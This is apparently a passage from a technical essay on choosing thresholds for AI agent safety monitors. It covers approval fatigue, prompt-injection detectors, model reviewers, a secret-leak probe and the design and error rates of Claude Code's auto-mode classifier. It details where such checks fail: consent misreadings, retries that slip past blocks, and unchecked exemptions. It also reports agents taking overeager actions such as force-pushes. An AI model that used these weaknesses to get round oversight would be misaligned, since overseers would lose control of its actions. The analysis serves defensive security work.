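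The formula's estimate is close for one detector tested in *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) and too high for another. The first detector flagged 30.1% of 339 harmless tool outputs and would have stopped 69.1% of the 97 tasks they came from. With about 3.5 outputs per task, the formula gives 71%. The second flagged 31.9% of the outputs and would have stopped 53.6% of the tasks, while the formula gives 74%.

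A likely reason for the gap is that false alarms cluster within tasks. A detector that wrongly flags calendar entries because of their format will probably flag several in one scheduling task and none in a banking task. The first flag already stops the task, so later flags add to the FPR without stopping more tasks. If a detector with a 30% FPR flagged either every output in a task or none, it would stop only 30% of equally long tasks. If its flags were instead spread as evenly as possible, at 3.5 outputs per task, it would stop every task.

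Tasks also differ in length. If half of them had one output and half had six, the average would still be 3.5, but independent flags at a rate of 30.1% would stop about 59% of tasks instead of 71%. A team can avoid this error by running the detector on complete tasks and counting how many it stops.

Even a count of interruptions can misrepresent the burden on users. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through 18 actions. Letting some of them write standing rules in advance cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but their total time, including time spent writing the rules, was not reliably lower.

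### When false alarms weaken attention to real ones

A false alarm can also make the reviewer less likely to notice the next real attack. Let D be the direct cost of one false alarm, A the number of real attacks flagged each day, and L the loss averted if the reviewer responds correctly to one. Let δ be the drop in the reviewer's chance of doing so when one more false alarm arrives each day. Then

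C_FP = D + A × L × δ.

At a 1% FPR, the company's exfiltration detector flags 0.4 leaks a day, each worth $50,000. If one more daily false alarm lowered the reviewer's chance of recognising a leak by 0.1 percentage points, the second term would be 0.4 × $50,000 × 0.001 = $20. The false alarm would then cost $25 in total, $20 of which would not appear in records of staff time.

This can change which threshold is best. Suppose the reviewer would recognise every flagged leak if there were no false alarms, and each false alarm per day multiplies the chance of recognising a leak by 0.998. With 1,340 false alarms a day, the reviewer would recognise only about 7% of flagged leaks. The company would lose about $54,400 a day, more than the $50,000 it would lose with no detector. The best FPR would be about 0.9% instead of 13.4%, close to the 1% cap that looked too strict when every false alarm cost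 $5.

Flags from different threat classes can also take up the same reviewer's attention. If the same reviewer handled advert flags, each one, right or wrong, would cost about $33 at that new setting in leaks that the reviewer no longer recognised. An advert does only $20 of harm, so the company should keep advert flags out of that queue.

The size of δ is hard to determine. In *A Controlled Experiment*, 51 participants each judged 50 simulated alarms. For one group 50% of the alarms were false, and for the other 86% were, so precision was 50% and 14%. The group with more false alarms took about 40% longer. A median of 33% of the alarms it passed on to a senior analyst were real, compared with 80% in the other group.

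But the experiment found no significant drop in the share of real attacks that participants caught. The median was around 85% in both groups. The mean was lower in the group with more false alarms, at 69% against 78%, and the experiment had too few participants to rule out a real effect. The session also lasted under an hour, and the researchers cite earlier work in which people missed more attacks when 99% of alarms were false. That rate is closer to the exfiltration detector's, where false alarms outnumber real ones by about 2,000 to one.

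### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve every action is like using a detector that flags everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so we should expect a high rate. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests they read plans more carefully than permission prompts.

To test this, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while Claude Code's classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The classifier missed only six of the commands that testers stopped.

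Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, which would make δ very roughly 0.2 percentage points per prompt. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, since testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, or cared less because the code wasn't theirs.

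Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and this test didn't measure false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The result is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands when they have to answer many prompts, but not that the classifier's threshold is well chosen.

Hossain and colleagues measured both errors. With a plain prompt, participants approved 55% of unsafe actions and refused 8.3% of harmless ones. With the best of three fuller displays, which showed how earlier steps led to the action, they approved 24% of unsafe actions and refused 14% of harmless ones, and took about twice as long to decide. These reviewers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, perhaps partly because half the actions they saw were unsafe, and people look harder for attacks when they have just found several.

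Yan's results also suggest that people can supervise an agent reasonably well for a short time. In her 18-action sessions, participants who approved each action separately blocked 20 percentage points more overreach than those who wrote rules, while automated review blocked about 14 points more. The rule-writers saw fewer prompts but were no more careful, personally approving 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group. Human approval did at least as well as a model here, the opposite of Anthropic's result. A reviewer who sees a few unusual actions a day may be far more useful than one who sees hundreds of routine ones.

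### Users who switch the control off

If a detector interrupts people often enough, some will turn it off or write rules to get around it. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking them. That share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which have nearly the same effect, at another 43%. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

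*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links this behaviour to damage. In 290 reports of agents harming users' files, problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to run without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the command's effect clear. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so the figures can't show how risky automatic approval is overall.

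Security teams do the same with their own tools. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of card data from Target, an American retailer. A new detector found the malware and one SOC passed the alarm to another, which ignored it. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had disabled that function. The researchers say this is common because frequent false alarms make most SOCs unwilling to let a tool take any action that might disrupt the business. They also cite a study in which analysts didn't regard false positives as a major problem, so the reaction isn't universal.

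To include this cost, the company can add h × V to C_FP, where h is the chance that one more false alarm leads a user to switch the detector off, and V is the value of the protection lost while it is off. At its best setting in the original example, the exfiltration detector saves the company $26,750 a day, which is about $270 for each of its 100 developers, or roughly $8,000 per developer a month. If one false alarm in 1,000 led a developer to switch the detector off for a month, each false alarm would cost an extra $8, more than the original $5. Nobody seems to have measured h for agents, but a company could estimate it by checking whether users who had more false alarms last month are more likely to have added a blanket rule since.

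A company can reduce these losses by interrupting people less, without loosening the detector. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code shows 84% fewer prompts when it runs commands automatically inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the commands can reach. This works only if the sandbox is set up correctly.

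A user who switches off the prompts may still be watching the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. For those users, V is smaller than the full value of the detector, though an interruption after a secret has left the company prevents little of the harm.

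## When should a suspicious action be blocked, and when sent to a reviewer?

When the detector flags a call, the company can either block it or send it to a reviewer, who may be a person or a slower model. Blocking has a downside only if the call was harmless, whereas a review always takes time.

### Allow, review or block

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, a study of prompt-injection detectors from eBay, use illustrative costs of 1 for blocking a harmless input, 100 for missing an attack and 0.5 for a review. Let p again be the probability that an input is harmful. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the expected costs are

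- allow: 100p
- block: 1 − p
- review: 0.5.

Reviewing has a lower expected loss than allowing when 100p > 0.5, or p > 0.005, and a lower expected loss than blocking when 1 − p > 0.5, or p < 0.5. The company should therefore allow actions with p below 0.005, block those with p above 0.5, and review those in between. Without a reviewer, it would block actions with p above 1/101, or about 0.01, and allow the rest.

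A review reduces expected loss the most at that old threshold, where allowing and blocking both have an expected loss of about 0.99. The reduction shrinks to zero at 0.5, even though the detector is least sure there. A team that can review only a few inputs should therefore start with those near 0.01. Similarly, *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the priority of reviewing a language model's answer should depend on the likely damage, the cost of the review and whether anyone can fix the error, as well as on the chance that the answer is wrong.

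The three-way rule dates back to at least 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes Chow's version from that year, which assigns a penalty of 1 to both kinds of error and a penalty of c to declining to decide. The classifier declines when p is between c and 1 − c, so if c is 0.2, it declines between 0.2 and 0.8. The range is symmetrical because both errors have the same penalty.

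*Act or Escalate?* (2026) applies the idea to agents that can either act or ask a human. If asking costs c_ℓ and a wrong action costs c_w, the agent should act only when its confidence is at least 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. With costs of 0.5 and 100, the agent needs 99.5% confidence, so the probability of a wrong action can be at most 0.005, which matches the lower limit. The paper also proves that the expected cost rises as the agent's confidence moves further from the true probability of being right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that exact probabilities are impossible to get in practice, and describes a method that instead picks two points on the ROC curve, one for each threshold, to minimise the total cost.

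### What happens when reviewers make mistakes

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out that Chow's rule treats the second opinion as always right. If the reviewer instead misses 10% of attacks but never refuses a harmless input, the expected loss from a review is 0.5 + 10p, because a tenth of the attacks still get through, each with a loss of 100.

- Reviewing beats allowing when 100p > 0.5 + 10p, so above 0.5/90, or about 0.0056.
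- Reviewing beats blocking when 1 − p > 0.5 + 10p, so below 0.5/11, or about 0.045.

The lower limit hardly changes, but the upper limit falls from 0.5 to 0.045. At p = 0.1, for example, the average loss is 0.9 from blocking and 1.5 from reviewing, of which 0.5 is for the review itself and 1.0 is for the attacks that the reviewer lets through.

If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of attacks, as Anthropic's paid testers did, the expected loss from a review is 0.5 + 86.4p, where p is the probability that the action is an attack. Review is then better than allowing the action only when p is above 0.037, and better than blocking it only when p is below 0.0057. No value of p meets both conditions, so review is never the best choice at this catch rate.

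Reviewers also refuse harmless inputs. The table adds error rates for the people Hossain and colleagues timed, because that study measured both kinds of error. The table is only an illustration, since it combines Lan and colleagues' costs with error rates from unrelated experiments.

| Reviewer | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs refused | Range of p worth reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 0.005–0.5 |
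| Misses one attack in ten | 10% | 0% | 0.0056–0.045 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 24% | 14% | 0.0084–0.0145 |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | 55% | 8.3% | None |
| Anthropic's testers | 86.4% | 0% (assumed) | None |

A short test shows whether a reviewer is worth having at all. Write C_R for the cost of a review. Comparing the three options at the point where allowing and blocking cost the same gives the condition

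share of attacks caught − share of harmless inputs refused > C_R × (1/C_FP + 1/C_FN).

With the costs above, the right side is 0.505. Hossain and colleagues' best display passes with a score of 0.62, but the plain prompt fails at 0.37.

When a miss is very expensive, the right side is close to C_R/C_FP, so the main comparison is between the cost of a review and the cost of a mistaken block. A 15-minute investigation that costs $22.50 is never worthwhile if blocking a harmless call costs $5, however good the investigator is. If a mistaken block ruins a $50 task, the same investigation is worthwhile for some calls as long as the difference between the two shares is above 0.45.

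A reviewer's miss rate can also depend on how many actions the detector sends for review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to 20%. The workload is 125 hand-labelled actions by a coding agent, most of them deliberately hard to judge.

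| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through | Same, if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was always less safe than reviewing about two-thirds. This result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not measure, so it only justifies testing real reviewers at different workloads. It does mean that a company can't look up its reviewers' miss rate and then set the review range, because widening the range adds reviews, which may raise the miss rate and so narrow the range worth reviewing.

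### When the reviewer is a model

Many systems send doubtful cases to another model, as Claude Code's two-stage classifier does. Lan and colleagues tested this arrangement on 47,611 inputs with three gates: Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, a small injection classifier. Each gate classified some inputs itself and passed the rest to GPT-5.5 for a final verdict. The researchers then found the point at which the whole system first missed at most 1% of attacks.

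| Gate | Inputs sent to GPT-5.5 | Harmless inputs blocked | Mean cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 91.89% | 40.6% | 1.387 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 92.45% | 43.7% | 1.394 |
| Jev | 92.55% | 45.8% | 1.349 |

At that point the gates save little time. The average decision takes 3.7 to 3.9 seconds, compared with 3.9 seconds for GPT-5.5 alone. According to *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which uses Jev to screen the work of other agents, a screen saves money only if it costs less than a full review multiplied by the share of items it keeps away from the reviewer. With 92% of inputs going to the reviewer, the screen would have to cost less than 8% of the cost of a full review.

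The gates had to send so many cases to reviewers because they were often wrong with high confidence. Before calibration, the larger Prompt Guard assigned an average attack probability of about 1% to the attacks it missed at a threshold of 0.5. A gate that sends its least certain cases first sends those attacks last. Rescaling the scores to make them less extreme improved their calibration but kept the cases in the same order, so the result did not change.

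These results don't show that a company must review nine inputs in ten, because attacks made up 88.2% of the test set, most of them from a single benchmark. At that rate, the average input's probability of being an attack is far above 0.5, the point beyond which even a perfect reviewer isn't worth paying for. Blocking every input without review would have cost 0.118 per input, less than a tenth of what any of the three systems cost.

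The escalation rate also depends on the mix of attacks and harmless inputs. For the larger Prompt Guard, the totals are consistent with sending anywhere from 31% to 100% of harmless inputs to review. If 1% of inputs were attacks, the same settings could therefore send anywhere from about a third to nearly all of the traffic to review.

The other problem is the reviewer's own threshold. Lan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 reject any input to which it gave an attack probability of at least 5.3%. At that threshold, it caught every attack in a calibration sample but also rejected 98.6% of the harmless inputs. Such a reviewer scores 0.014 on the test above, where it needs 0.505, so sending it an input amounts to incurring a loss of 0.5 to block that input.

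GPT-5.5 may have behaved the same way in the main test, even though the whole system blocked less than half of the harmless inputs. The gates decided about 8% of all inputs without the reviewer, and the harmless inputs that got through made up only about 7%, so the gates alone could have let all of those through.

With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, GPT-5.5 missed 17.1% of attacks and rejected 13.0% of harmless inputs, a score of 0.70. It would be worth using for p between about 0.008 and 0.02 if it did as well on the doubtful cases as it did overall, which is optimistic because those cases are presumably harder. Pushing its misses to zero first had made this reviewer useless, so a team has to set the reviewer's threshold from the costs, as it does for the gate.

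Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) got a better result with a different way of choosing what to escalate. In *Send a SCOUT First*, they train a small model to predict which of several lightweight detectors are likely to be right about a given input. The system runs those detectors and consults GPT-4o only when their vote is too close. On 450 examples, it missed 6.3% of attacks and took 40% less time than having GPT-4o read every input, which missed 11.8%.

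Partial review can catch more attacks than full review because the low-compute detectors catch some that GPT-4o misses. However, it passed 92.8% of harmless inputs, down from 97.9% with full review. If a missed attack counts 100 times as much as a false alarm, partial review is better when more than about 1 input in 110 is an attack, before counting the time saved. The difference in misses is only 14 attacks, so it needs to be confirmed in a larger test.

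Adding a reviewer can also improve detection very little. In *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026), which concerns malicious software, not agents, a language model reviewed 31.1% of 12,439 cases. The mean cost per case doubled and the mean decision time rose from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, while F1 improved by 0.0041. Even a small gain could be worthwhile if the additional attacks caught were expensive ones, but F1 doesn't weight attacks by their cost.

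### Flagging a call and halting a session

A block stops one call, whereas a halt ends the whole session. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) shows how much this difference matters for a leak detector. One agent can read a secret that its operator has told it to keep private, such as a credential for releasing software. A second agent asks for the secret over up to 20 rounds. The first agent sometimes refuses throughout and sometimes gives in.

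The detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and scores each model call before the agent writes anything. Raghav set the threshold so that the probe flagged 5% of calls in sessions where nobody asked for the secret. In new sessions with the model Qwen3-32B, it caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%. It flagged 5.5% of calls in the sessions where the agent refused throughout. About a quarter of all the calls it flagged were real leaks.

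The probe's result is respectable if each flag only sends one call to a reviewer. If each flag halts the agent, the probe would have halted 30 of the 51 sessions (59%) in which the agent did nothing wrong. The median session had 23 scored calls, so independent flags at a 5% rate would have halted about 69% of sessions. The actual share is lower because the flags cluster somewhat, but they don't cluster nearly enough to prevent frequent false halts.

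Raghav then looked for a threshold that would halt no more than about one harmless session in twenty. At that setting the probe caught 10 of the 38 leaking sessions by the time of the leak, or 26%. The looser threshold had raised an alarm in 33 of the 38 by then, or 87%, so the drop is slightly larger than from 82% to 26%.

The 26% has a 95% interval of 3% to 58%, and Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test sessions to show the trade-off. A threshold chosen on the training sessions did not hold up on the test sessions, where it halted 29% of the harmless ones. All the sessions also follow one template, with made-up secrets that a simple text filter could have caught. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but with any detector, the chance of a false alarm in a session would grow with the number of calls checked.

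In the running example, suppose a halt costs $50, a review costs $0.90, and the reviewers make the same errors as the people who used Hossain and colleagues' best display.

| Response | Cost per harmless session | Leaks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Halt at the strict threshold | $2.00 | 26% |
| Halt at the loose threshold | $29.40 | 87% |
| Review flagged calls at the loose threshold | $2.40 | 62% |

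Reviewing costs nearly the same as strict halting, including about a dollar for harmless calls that the reviewer refuses, and stops more than twice as many leaks. But the limit of one session in twenty is a cap on false alarms, and any such cap implies a ratio between the cost of a missed leak and the cost of a false alarm. If a leak costs $50,000, halting at the loose threshold is better than halting at the strict one whenever more than about 1 session in 1,100 ends in a leak.

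Each response needs its own threshold, based on its cost and on how much more harm it prevents than a milder response would. Suppose that blocking a call that might leak a secret costs $5 if the call is harmless, but leaves a 10% chance that a hijacked agent finds another way to send the secret. Halting the agent costs $50 and removes that chance. Compared with blocking, halting costs $45 more if the call is harmless and saves $5,000 on average if it isn't, so halting is worthwhile only when the probability that the call is harmful is above 45/5,045, or about 0.009. Blocking is worthwhile when that probability is above about 0.0001. A company that used one threshold for both responses would halt far too often or block far too rarely.

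Requiring a second detector to agree before halting anything did not catch more leaks in Raghav's tests, which paired the probe with Jev and with a simple text classifier. Both read the same conversation as the probe. The best pairing caught 9 leaking sessions, while the probe alone caught 10 at the same limit on harmless halts. The second detector missed most leaks at such strict settings, so requiring agreement mostly discarded correct alarms. Raghav recommends a reviewer with different information, such as one that can read the agent's drafted reply before it is sent.

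### Routing by impact, whatever the score

Some guidance bases the decision on the action's potential impact as well as the detector's confidence. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute and three AWS specialists wrote a chapter on securing agents. According to Help Net Security, they advise sending high-impact actions to a human whatever the detector's confidence, and letting low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high. In AWS's *Agentic security*, Rittenhouse describes the chapter's similar approach to incidents, which is to contain some behaviours immediately and leave others to human judgment.

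The cost rule supports much of this. With a $50,000 leak, a $5 block and the same imperfect $0.90 reviewer, reviewing costs less than allowing once p is above about 1 in 24,000. No company is likely to have enough confirmed leaks to check whether its detector's scores are accurate at that level. If a company can't tell from the scores which high-impact calls are safe enough to skip, reviewing all of them is a sensible shortcut.

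The advice to require a human checkpoint for every high-impact call is weaker for calls that already look dangerous. In the same example, blocking is better than reviewing once the probability of a leak, p, exceeds about 1 in 3,500 (0.03%), because the reviewer approves 24% of unsafe actions. If a mistaken block ruined a $50 task, review would be the better choice for p between roughly 0.02% and 0.35%, but a call with a 10% chance of being a leak would still be far above that range.

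Whether a checkpoint is worth its cost also depends on how many calls it reviews and how rare the harm is. Suppose, as before, that 500 of the company's daily calls send data outside and that all leaks happen in them. Reviewing every one takes about five hours and costs $450, and refusing harmless calls by mistake costs another $350. With one leak a day, this prevents $38,000 of damage. If leaks occurred in only 1 call in a million, it would prevent $380 of damage a day and still cost $800.

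People at Amazon disagree about how well human checkpoints work. Brandwine, of Amazon's security team, says in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* that approvers start well, then do an okay job, and that "pretty quickly they’ll be doing a poor job". AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* also warns that sending every action to a person leads to automatic approval, but still recommends review for decisions that human judgment would change, and only for those. These positions are compatible only if the list of high-impact actions stays short.

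The company therefore needs a reliable way to decide what goes on the list. AWS says the final decision should be based on fixed rules, because a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent might follow an injected instruction to call a request low-risk. It would let read-only operations run, require one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes, and set stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* is less strict. It lets low-risk, reversible actions run automatically, notifies an operator about medium-risk ones, and requires approval only for those that are high-risk or irreversible. The less strict scheme seems much more realistic for a coding agent, which makes small changes all day.

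A system can also check reversibility one call at a time. *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of actions that would undo a proposed change, and refuses the change unless it finds one that scores at least 0.8. On simulated airline customer-service tasks, this raised the average task score of one small model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.35 to 0.46, so refusing irreversible actions need not make an agent less useful. Another version asks the user to confirm instead, unless a recent message already contains words of consent. It finds those words by simple pattern matching, which could mistake a "yes" to another question for approval.

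A checkpoint also has to come before the damage. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply is sent limits only that action. The agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route. Fixed limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data reduce the harm a reviewer could miss. Effects that must not happen automatically call for a hard deny, because OpenAI says advisory checks, including review by a model, should never be the only protection against them.

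Finally, the company has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for review. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or falls back to a safe default, typically a block. With no reviewer, the two-way rule applies again, and blocking has the lower expected loss only when p is above p*. Since p* would be about 0.0001 for a possible leak but 0.2 for a possible advert, the agent should usually carry on if nobody answers a request about an advert.

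## How do deployed agents set their tolerances?

In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, replaces most permission prompts with a model's decision. Anthropic has published error rates for each stage of this gate, so readers can roughly estimate how harmful misses and false alarms would have to be to justify the design. Auto mode appeared on 24 March 2026 (Willison, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and was optional at first. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, so companies that keep the default settings adopt Anthropic's tolerance for false alarms.

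### What reaches the classifier

Claude Code's auto mode lets many calls through without checking them. A fixed allowlist covers tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and users can add their own rules. When auto mode starts, Claude Code sets aside any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because the most damaging commands would otherwise skip the check. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip it. Anthropic reasons that people can review those edits through version control, so routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a classifier.

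Both exemptions are equivalent to setting the threshold so high that the detector never flags anything. This is sensible if a miss does almost no harm. Reading a secret key meets that condition because the damage comes when the agent sends the key somewhere, and that later call is checked.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and files outside the project. In the March design, the classifier was a Claude Sonnet 4.6 model with more than twenty rules about what to block. Stage one answers with a single token, block or allow. If it answers block, stage two reads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. The two prompts differ only in their last instruction, which tells stage one to err on the side of blocking and stage two to reason carefully. Anthropic therefore sets its false-alarm tolerance through the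 wording of an instruction rather than a numeric threshold.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This keeps injected text away from the classifier and prevents a persuasive explanation from the agent from swaying the decision. Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier perform worse on a test of overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

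### The six error rates

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts at data exfiltration. The sample of 52 is too small to give a precise miss rate.

| | Benign calls blocked (FPR) | Overeager actions missed (FNR) | Exfiltration attempts missed (FNR) |
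|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Stage two reviews the calls that stage one flags. As the table shows, it clears about 95% of the harmless ones, but also 4% of the exfiltration attempts and 11% of the overeager actions. The share of attacks it catches minus the share of harmless calls it refuses is 0.91 for exfiltration and 0.84 for overeager actions. People using Hossain and colleagues' best display scored 0.62 on the same measure, though on different material.

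In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite shared history.

The March design had no separate tolerance for exfiltration. Its miss rate was lower for exfiltration than for well-meant overreach, probably because sending credentials to an unknown address is easier to recognise.

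### The cost ratio behind the second stage

Adding stage two cuts the FPR by 8.1 percentage points and raises the miss rate for exfiltration by 3.9 points. With π again as the base rate, it saves (1 − π) × 0.081 × C_FP per call in false alarms and adds π × 0.039 × C_FN in missed leaks. The second stage therefore pays only if

C_FN/C_FP < (0.081/0.039) × (1 − π)/π.

If 1 call in 10,000 is an exfiltration attempt, the limit on the cost ratio is about 20,800. For overeager actions at the same base rate, the limit is about 7,800 because the miss rate rises by 10.4 points instead of 3.9. Anthropic doesn't state a cost ratio or a base rate. The limits are inversely proportional to the base rate, so if exfiltration attempts were ten times rarer, their limit would be about ten times higher.

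The running example's cost ratio for exfiltration is 10,000, so the second stage would save the company money. The table is based on the assumptions that the company's calls resemble those of Anthropic's employees and that the company has one leak attempt a day.

| | False alarms a day | Cost of false alarms | Cost of missed leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 850 | $4,250 | $900 | $5,150 |
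| Both stages | 40 | $200 | $2,850 | $3,050 |

If overeager actions also had a cost ratio of 10,000, and there were no other harm to prevent, stage two would add about $1,150 a day to the company's costs. But most overeager actions probably cost the company less than leaking a production key. Deleting a colleague's branch, for example, might waste a morning.

Each of these limits treats one class as the only reason for a flag. But a false alarm interrupts the agent once, whichever rule caused it, so the company should add the harms together. Stage two saves about $4,050 a day in false alarms and adds $1,950 in missed leaks, which leaves $2,100 to cover the extra overeager actions it lets through. With one attempt of each kind a day, stage two is worth having if an overeager action costs less than about $20,000 on average.

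The figures also give a lower limit on the cost ratio. The full pipeline catches 94.3% of exfiltration attempts at an FPR of 0.4%, so at the same base rate it is better than no classifier if the cost ratio is above about 42. Anthropic's choice is thus consistent with any exfiltration cost ratio from 42 to 20,800. This range is wide and doesn't account for computing costs or the intermediate settings Anthropic could have chosen, but it does rule out the view that the classifier is far too lax for a company like the one in the example.

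### What happens after a refusal

Anthropic says that a 0.4% false-positive rate would be a serious usability problem if every false positive ended the session. If errors were independent, 55% of sessions with 200 checked calls would contain at least one false positive. Under Anthropic's "deny-and-continue" approach, the agent is instead told not to get around the block and tries again, so a false positive usually leads to one retry.

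When false alarms cost less, the cost ratio rises and the case for stage two weakens. Suppose a retry costs $0.50 instead of $5. A $50,000 leak then has a cost ratio of 100,000, well above the limit of 20,800. Stage one alone would cost the company about $1,325 a day, compared with $2,870 for both stages. On these numbers, Anthropic could afford to block many more possible leaks than it does.

One argument against doing so is that Claude Code stops the agent and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no one is available, it ends the process. With stage one alone, a harmless session of 200 checked calls would average 17 false refusals, and about a quarter of these sessions would reach 20. With both stages, the average is 0.8, and almost none would reach 20 if errors were independent, so a session that does is worth a person's attention. But false alarms can cluster.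 An agent that keeps trying to push to a legitimate but unlisted server could be refused three times in a row.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through, so the number of attempts needs a limit. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of passing, an agent would have a 16% chance of succeeding before its third refusal in a row. At the 17% miss rate for overeager actions, the chance would be 43%. Both figures are probably too high, because a classifier that flags an action once is likely to flag it again.

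When a string of refusals reaches the limit, Claude Code falls back to manual approval, which caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of paid testers. A user whose agent has just stopped may look more closely than those testers did.

### Is a hard deny just a very high cost ratio?

By August 2026, Anthropic had added a hard deny for data exfiltration. A user who wants to send code or secrets outside has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

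In Anthropic's configuration guide, a "soft deny" covers destructive actions such as force-pushing. A listed exception or a specific request from the user can override it, but neither can override a "hard deny". Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" counts as a specific request, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't.

A high cost ratio can justify ignoring apparent consent. In the running example, the threshold for a leak is about 1 in 10,000, so blocking an upload that the user seems to have approved is right if such signs of approval are misleading more often than that. They probably are, given how often the classifier misread consent in Anthropic's tests. For an action that would do $500 of damage, the threshold is about 1 in 100, and a specific request from the user is much more likely to be enough to justify allowing it.

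Even so, a hard deny is a different kind of rule from a cost ratio. The classifier first decides whether an action is exfiltration, and it can be wrong. If it decides that the action is exfiltration, the rule blocks it, however strong the evidence of consent. Under a finite cost ratio, strong enough evidence of consent would let the action through. An infinite ratio would set the threshold at zero and block every call with any chance of leaking data, which for a coding agent means nearly every push.

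With a hard deny, an attacker gains nothing by making an upload look approved. But a mistaken hard deny does more harm than a mistaken soft one, because the agent may have no safer way to do what the user wants. If the user responds by leaving auto mode for the rest of the day, the company also loses the classifier's protection against everything else.

Companies that need a firmer rule can use the separate permissions system, which runs before the classifier. A deny rule there blocks matching actions even if the user approves of them or the classifier would allow them, but it covers only the patterns someone thought to list.

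Companies can also remove the built-in rule against exfiltration by accident. A custom list of hard denies replaces the defaults, including this rule, unless the list contains a marker that keeps them.

### Checking where the data is going

Along with the hard deny, Anthropic gave the classifier rules about which kinds of data may go where. Before a push or a pull request runs, the gate checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. A push that would be routine to a team's private repository may leak data if the repository is public.

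By default, auto mode trusts only the working folder and the servers already linked to its repository. It treats any other destination as a possible route for exfiltration until the company lists it as trusted. According to Anthropic, adding the company's code-hosting account and main internal services removes the most common false positives, such as blocked pushes to the company's own repositories. Listing trusted destinations is better than raising the threshold because it reduces false alarms without raising the miss rate for unlisted destinations.

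The gate treats a repository as private unless its host and name, or evidence in the conversation that the classifier can read, suggest otherwise. A team working on a public repository should therefore say so in its settings. A private repository is an acceptable destination for confidential work, but never automatically for secrets or personal data.

### What later tests found

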